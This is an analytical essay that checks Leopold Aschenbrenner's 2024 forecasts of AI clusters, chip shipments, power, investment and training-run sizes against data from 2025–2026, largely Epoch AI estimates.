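Aschenbrenner expected costs to fall even as clusters grew, and some of the saving was in line with his essay. He credited better algorithms with half an order of magnitude of progress a year, which compounds to a factor of 16 over the 29 months between the end of GPT-4's training and R1's release. A developer who matched GPT-4 in January 2025 with a sixteenth of its computing would have been exactly on his trend. The comparison is rough, because R1 was better than GPT-4 at math and coding.

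The usual reply to the DeepSeek objection is that cheaper computing raises demand. Suppose the price of an AI task falls by 90%. If customers then buy five times as many tasks, total spending halves, but if they buy twenty times as many, it doubles. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Aschenbrenner had made a similar assumption about power, expecting developers to use any gain in efficiency to do more computing.

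Spending kept rising. Axios' *AI infrastructure's all-out spending spree* (2025) reported in March that Nvidia and xAI were joining a large infrastructure fund set up by investors including Microsoft and BlackRock. That summer Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. *Inside the relentless race for AI capacity* (2025) cited a McKinsey estimate that the world would need $5.2 trillion of investment in data centers by 2030. None of this proves that cheaper AI had raised demand enough to pay for the buildout. Axios noted that investors were betting on demand that did not yet exist, and in August Burch (2025), in *Economics of the AI Build-Out*, was still asking whether falling unit costs and fast-rising total costs would eventually make the business model unworkable.

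Even if the reply is right, it supports the forecast of total spending more than the forecast of a trillion-dollar machine, because companies can serve extra customers from many separate data centers. The argument for a giant training cluster is that a developer with DeepSeek's methods and a hundred times its chips should end up with a better model. But that model might not earn back the cost of the cluster. Dubach observes that new algorithms spread through published papers and reverse engineering. If rivals can, within months, cheaply copy most of a new model's abilities, the owner of a trillion-dollar cluster has only those months to charge high prices.

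### Building in the Gulf

In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner argued against building AI clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, some of which were offering money and plentiful electricity. He thought the clusters companies were planning in 2024 might train and run superintelligence. A host government with physical access to the machines could more easily steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The government could also seize the data center, or gain influence just because others knew it could.

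He told Patel that if a quarter of the computing were in these countries and their governments seized it, the United States would keep only a 3:1 advantage. If American companies could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, the Gulf could run 33 million, which he thought might be enough to develop new biological weapons. He worried much less about making chips abroad, which he compared to having uranium deposits abroad. He compared putting the AGI data center there to building and storing nuclear weapons in another country.

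Seizure is a serious danger only if the Gulf has a large share of the world's computing. Theft doesn't depend on size in the same way, because every data center that runs a model has a copy of its weights. His argument therefore also covers fairly small inference sites if they run the most advanced models.

The US government approved the kind of deal Aschenbrenner had warned against. Dubach reports that Stargate UAE, in the United Arab Emirates, is to grow to 5 GW, starting with 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026. HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, has deployed 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorized 70,000 GB300s for HUMAIN and G42, the Emirati company that owns the Stargate UAE site.

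Stargate UAE is still small compared with Aschenbrenner's example. Epoch AI projected that it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026, at most 5% of the number he thought the world's chip makers would ship in 2024. Epoch expects 2 million by the start of 2028. The risk of theft begins when the first advanced model runs there, but the site would have to grow much more before seizing it gave anyone the share of computing he described.

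### A slower trend line

Aschenbrenner took his growth rate from the computing used in training runs. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues measured the machines instead. They collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. To qualify, a system had to occupy a single campus, be capable of training large models, and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. They fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

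Performance grew 2.5-fold a year. About half of this came from using more chips and half from using better ones, each improving 1.6-fold a year. The cost of the hardware grew 1.9-fold a year and power about twofold. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, xAI's system in Memphis, and Pilz and colleagues extended the trends from there:

| Date | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
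| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The 2030 system in this projection draws less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. It has 20 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million, a factor of 5, and each uses 0.45 kilowatts instead of 1, a factor of 2.2. Multiplied together, these two factors account for the full 11-fold difference in power.

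The lower power per unit comes from better chips. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt improved 34% a year, while Aschenbrenner used a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Colossus needed 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so his figure was too low for 2025, and if chips keep improving, it will be much too high for 2030.

The factor of 5 is less reliable. Colossus, with 200,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, was almost exactly on Aschenbrenner's line, so the two projections diverge only after that. Over a little more than five years, growing 3.2-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold produces a gap of about 3.5 times, and most of the rest is rounding. The slower rate counts only 16-bit arithmetic and includes government machines, which grew more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found threefold annual growth, close to Aschenbrenner's rate, when they counted only company-owned systems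 and rated each at its fastest number format. Counting only company systems would also raise the power forecast, but changing the number format would not affect it.

Their $200 billion covers only hardware. They estimate that the data center itself costs about $10 billion per GW, which adds $90 billion and brings the total to $290 billion, compared with Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion. If costs kept growing 1.9-fold a year, the leading system would cost $1 trillion around mid-2032 and draw around 30 GW. On this trend, Aschenbrenner expected a $1 trillion system two years too early and expected it to draw three times as much power as it would.

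The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs, so a few missing machines could shift the trend. No campus in early 2025 was known to exceed 1 GW, and Pilz and colleagues doubted that anyone could find 9 GW of power in one place by 2030. They expected companies to train across several sites instead, as Google and OpenAI had reportedly begun to do.

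### The June 2025 audit

A year after the essay came out, the writer of an audit posted on an online forum checked its forecasts against company statements, analysts' estimates and Epoch AI's data. Aschenbrenner's tables give figures only for even-numbered years, so the writer worked out where each trend should be in mid-2025:

| Forecast | Where it should be | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
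| World AI investment | about $300 billion a year | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips shipped in 2025 | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| AI's share of US electricity | about 3% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Revenue run rate | $10 billion by early 2025 | Microsoft passed it in January, OpenAI in June |
| Largest training job | about 300,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000–150,000 |

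According to the audit, total investment, chips and power were on schedule, and revenue was several months behind. The electricity figure is too high, because 7–9 GW of the 11–14 GW behind it was capacity that companies had under contract or construction. AI data centers already running were using only about 1% of US electricity.

The largest single job was furthest behind, by a factor of 2 to 3. The writer blamed the difficulty of networking, cooling and powering so many chips in one place, and thought there were enough chips to build something larger.

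Epoch AI later estimated that the largest site, Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, reached about 300,000 H100-equivalents on June 23, 2025. This is the size that Aschenbrenner's trend gives for that month.

The audit and Epoch measured different things. Sherwood News describes the New Carlisle project as 30 data centers at one site that power Anthropic's AI services, so some of the chips may be running those services while others train models. A site's capacity is the most that a training job there could use, and a job usually uses much less. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. The audit's writer, for example, relied on Zuckerberg's statement that Meta was training its Llama 4 model on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, and a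 reader replied that Llama 4 had used only 32,000.

Aschenbrenner's measure is the training cluster, a unit between a whole site and a single training job. A cluster can match his projection even if its biggest job uses only a third of it, but chips that merely share a campus don't count as one cluster. Whether New Carlisle matched the projection in June 2025 depends on how many of its 30 buildings Amazon had networked for training.

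## What had been built by December 2026, set against the projection

At the end of 2026 the largest AI data center was about the size Aschenbrenner had projected for that year, and the world was investing more in AI than he had forecast. The sites under construction for 2028 have half the computing and about a quarter of the power he projected. Developers were training individual models with much less computing than he expected.

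| Measure | Aschenbrenner's projection | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Largest site in 2026, computing | about 1 million H100-equivalents | about 1.1 million |
| Largest site in 2026, power | about 1 GW | about 1 GW of IT power, 1.2–1.3 GW with cooling |
| Largest site in 2026, cost | tens of billions of dollars | about $40 billion |
| Largest site in 2028, computing | about 10 million H100-equivalents | 5.1 million at the largest site under construction |
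| Largest site in 2028, power | about 10 GW | 2.3 GW of IT power at the largest site under construction |
| World AI investment in 2026 | about $500 billion | $720–740 billion of capex at four US companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips shipped in 2026 | tens of millions of H100-equivalents | roughly 30 million |
| AI's power worldwide in 2026, as a share of US electricity | 5%, for one year's chips | roughly 6%, for all chips in use |
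| Largest training run in 2026 | about 2 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest known run |

### The largest site

Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, the Tennessee site of SpaceX's AI division, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824 MW. IT power excludes cooling, which Aschenbrenner included. To account for it, Epoch normally adds 20% for companies such as Amazon and 40% for most others, which would bring New Carlisle to 1.24 GW and Colossus 2 to 1.32 GW.

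Colossus 2 also has the most computing power. In June Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and in November Epoch still called it the world's largest.

Epoch AI's researchers work mostly from satellite photographs, building permits and company statements. Their *Methodology* explains that AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. The researchers count the units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the power of the hardware inside. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit. But they once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got a badly wrong estimate of 1.5 GW for a single building.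 Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the researchers need other evidence for those.

Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, which for New Carlisle means between 740 and 1,450 MW. That range is too wide to show which of the three sites is largest, but narrow enough to show that Aschenbrenner's 1 GW was about right. He was also right about the cost. Epoch uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which puts New Carlisle at $39 billion.

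The growth rate is also close to Aschenbrenner's projection. Since August 2024, the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, compared with the 3.2-fold he projected. However, this estimate rests on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch's researchers varied the data within its likely errors, they got rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. From the same starting point in August 2024, 3.3-fold annual growth would reach 100 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030. The lowest rate would reach about 12 million by then, and the highest more than a billion.

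Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest site's IT power doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3-fold a year.

None of these sites is necessarily one training cluster. Three users share Colossus 2: SpaceX, Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

### What is under construction for 2028

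The size of the largest site will probably change little for most of 2027. In June, Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Google's Goodnight site would reach 2 million H100-equivalents and another at Cedar Rapids would reach 3.5 million. The Cedar Rapids site would bring the largest site back in line with Aschenbrenner's projection.

The known projects fall behind the projection in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has the most planned power of any site Epoch AI tracks, at 2,263 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4.5 million H100-equivalents there by the second quarter of 2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion. OpenAI's site in Doña Ana County has the most planned computing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028, on less power than Fairwater.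 Aschenbrenner projected 10 million, about twice as many. At his growth rate, computing doubles in about seven months, so on computing alone this would be a modest delay.

The power gap is wider, and a delay of a few months would not close most of it. Fairwater would draw about 2.7 GW with cooling, a little over a quarter of the 10 GW Aschenbrenner projected. The New Mexico site would need roughly half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, half of what he assumed.

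Epoch lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a good chance of being finished. Builders have been taking less than two years to go from empty land to a working data center, so a developer could begin a larger site in early 2027 and open it in 2028. Developers have announced many large sites. Cleanview's list of American data center projects includes a 9.7 GW campus in Utah, a 9.2 GW one in Ohio and a 7.65 GW one in Texas. The Texas developer gives 2027 as its opening year, and the other two give no year. Any of these campuses would come close to Aschenbrenner's figure if it opened at full size by 2028, but a developer can announce a campus long before it has the power, the chips or a customer.

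Training one model across several sites could close the computing gap without any of these. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects 4.2 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, by the end of 2028. Adding the New Mexico site and Abilene, which should have about 1 million, brings the total to 10.3 million, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner projected for a single cluster. The three sites would draw between 5 and 6 GW and cost around $160 billion.

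To train one model across sites several hundred kilometers apart, OpenAI would have to connect them and stop using them for anything else during training. Epoch says clusters spread over several campuses are uncommon, and that developers have so far demonstrated them only at scales smaller than the largest training runs. Microsoft seems to be preparing for such clusters. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes Fairwater as a blueprint for distributed supercomputing.

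OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over an adjacent 900 MW site. OpenAI's decision suggests that its main aim was not to build the largest possible single machine.

Aschenbrenner projected that a trillion-dollar cluster would draw 100 GW in 2030, which implies a cost of $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time. Its figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt when the power for cooling is included. At $30 billion per gigawatt, a trillion-dollar cluster would draw about 33 GW, a third of what he projected.

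### Investment and revenue

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that they spent over $210 billion of it in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Aschenbrenner had forecast about $500 billion worldwide.

Not all of this spending is for AI. Only $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in the third quarter went to AWS, its cloud business. If the split is the same all year, about $77 billion of Amazon's capex for the year is for its other businesses. Google said the vast majority of its spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI, with about 65% of that going to servers and networking and 35% to data centers. Some of that equipment will also run search, video and ordinary cloud services.

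Even so, the four companies' AI spending would be as low as $500 billion only if nearly a third of their capex went to other purposes. Their figures also leave out Oracle, SpaceX, every Chinese company and some of the data centers the four companies rent. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings. Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2026 was therefore probably too low.

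Chip sales support the same conclusion. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. By the end of 2025, buyers had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, which would add about 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The largest site would then hold about 3% of a year's shipments, between the 1–2% that Aschenbrenner's figures imply for 2024 and the 10% they imply for 2028.

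If spending rises 84% in a year and computing rises 150%, each dollar buys about 36% more computing than it did the year before, close to the 35% that Aschenbrenner's projection required. The agreement is partly luck, since the two growth rates cover different companies and periods, but it supports the cost side of his projection better than any evidence he could cite in 2024.

Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion in 2027, which is what Aschenbrenner forecast for the world. Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Google told them to expect a significant increase. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) count more than 24 GW of data centers in an advanced stage of construction for 2027, on 40 campuses. They were forecasting 43 GW for that year when the investor Brad Gerstner called their figure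 too aggressive and guessed 25 GW. They now expect more than 50 GW. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind the higher forecast, but Gerstner admitted that his number was a hunch. Under either forecast, the growth is mostly in the number of sites. The 40 campuses average about 600 MW each.

The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell to $62 billion in the 12 months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta. Google has also committed itself to $924 billion of future purchases, so it could not easily stop spending. Aschenbrenner had expected the companies to borrow, and an Epoch study of Anthropic in August concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Physical delays have already reduced spending at Microsoft, which cut its 2026 capex by $5 billion because other companies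 were late delivering capacity to it.

Aschenbrenner projected that a big technology company would reach a $100 billion revenue run rate from AI by mid-2026. Whether a company has reached that figure depends partly on what counts as AI revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary computing, storage and networking. He thinks AWS could have a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years.

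AI developers' payments for computing are easier to classify. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, Anthropic alone was paying its suppliers 40% of the amount in Aschenbrenner's test. But the payments are split among several suppliers, and some of the money may come from Anthropic's investors rather than its customers.

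Gains or losses at Aschenbrenner's own fund, Situational Awareness LP, are a worse test of his projection than any of these measures. If a fund holds $3 of shares for every $1 its investors put in, a 20% fall in the shares costs those investors 60%. Its lenders may then force the fund to sell before prices recover, even if every data center opens on schedule. Share prices also depend on what other investors already expected, so a fund can lose money on a correct forecast once most of the market believes it.

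### Electricity

Aschenbrenner expected the AI chips shipped in 2026 to need 5% as much electricity as the United States produces. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers* have a capacity of 20.4 GW including cooling, and typically use 60–80% of it. At 70%:

20.4 GW × 0.7 × 8.76 = 125 TWh a year, or 2.9% of US production

These sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing. If the rest uses power at the same rate, AI worldwide uses about 270 TWh a year, equivalent to 6.4% of US electricity production. Epoch's range for the sites' share of computing is 30% to 79%, so AI's power use could be equivalent to between 4% and 10% of US production. These estimates include older chips, while Aschenbrenner's 5% covers only one year's shipments, so his figure was probably somewhat high for 2026.

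Most of the tracked sites are in the United States, which suggests that AI was using at least 2% of the country's electricity, up from about 1% at the time of the 2025 audit. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) found that 403 very large data centers used at least 2.1% of US electricity between May 2024 and April 2025, for AI and everything else.

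Developers have turned to natural gas, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas plants planned for data centers' own use. It estimates that gas will supply 87% of the power for Anthropic's contracted American sites in 2028. The plants cost more and are less efficient than he assumed. Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators, or $2,000 per kilowatt, while he budgeted under $1,000 per kilowatt for a complete power plant. About 80% of the on-site capacity for Anthropic is engines and simple turbines instead of combined-cycle plants.

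Anthropic has contracted for 15 GW of computing in total, more than Aschenbrenner projected for his whole 2028 cluster, but spread over many sites. Capacity is similarly spread out in the International Energy Agency's count, which lists 93 large "AI factories" with a projected total of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*), or about 540 MW each.

### How much of this goes into training one model

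Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training run of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 operations, 100 times as many as GPT-4's. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from its attempts at tasks, according to a clarification on Twitter that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

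A site with 1 million H100-equivalents could do far more. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site would supply:

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^27 operations

A training run of 10^26 operations would take the site less than three days. In 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch uses to rate chips, the site would be twice as fast. The comparison somewhat understates the hardware a real run occupies, because in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

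Other laboratories have trained with more. Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, a quarter of what Aschenbrenner's projection requires, and in 2026 still described it as the largest known run. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so there may well have been larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses 3 × 10^26 for Anthropic's larger Claude Fable 5 and 1.5 × 10^27 for the run the company has postponed until January 2027. Before Kaplan's article came out, he had expected 6 × 10^27 for a leading model of 2027.

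Most of the capacity therefore goes to research, other models and answering users. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Their share is rising, as Aschenbrenner expected. Once it is large, their computing can grow only about as fast as the chip makers' output, which at present means 2.5-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

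Companies can answer users from many sites, so only a giant training run would justify a trillion-dollar cluster. Aschenbrenner's projection implies a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations in 2030, 400 times as many as Grok 4's. Epoch estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would close that gap in just under four years. But Kaplan's figures suggest that Anthropic, at least, has been improving its models without increasing training compute that fast.
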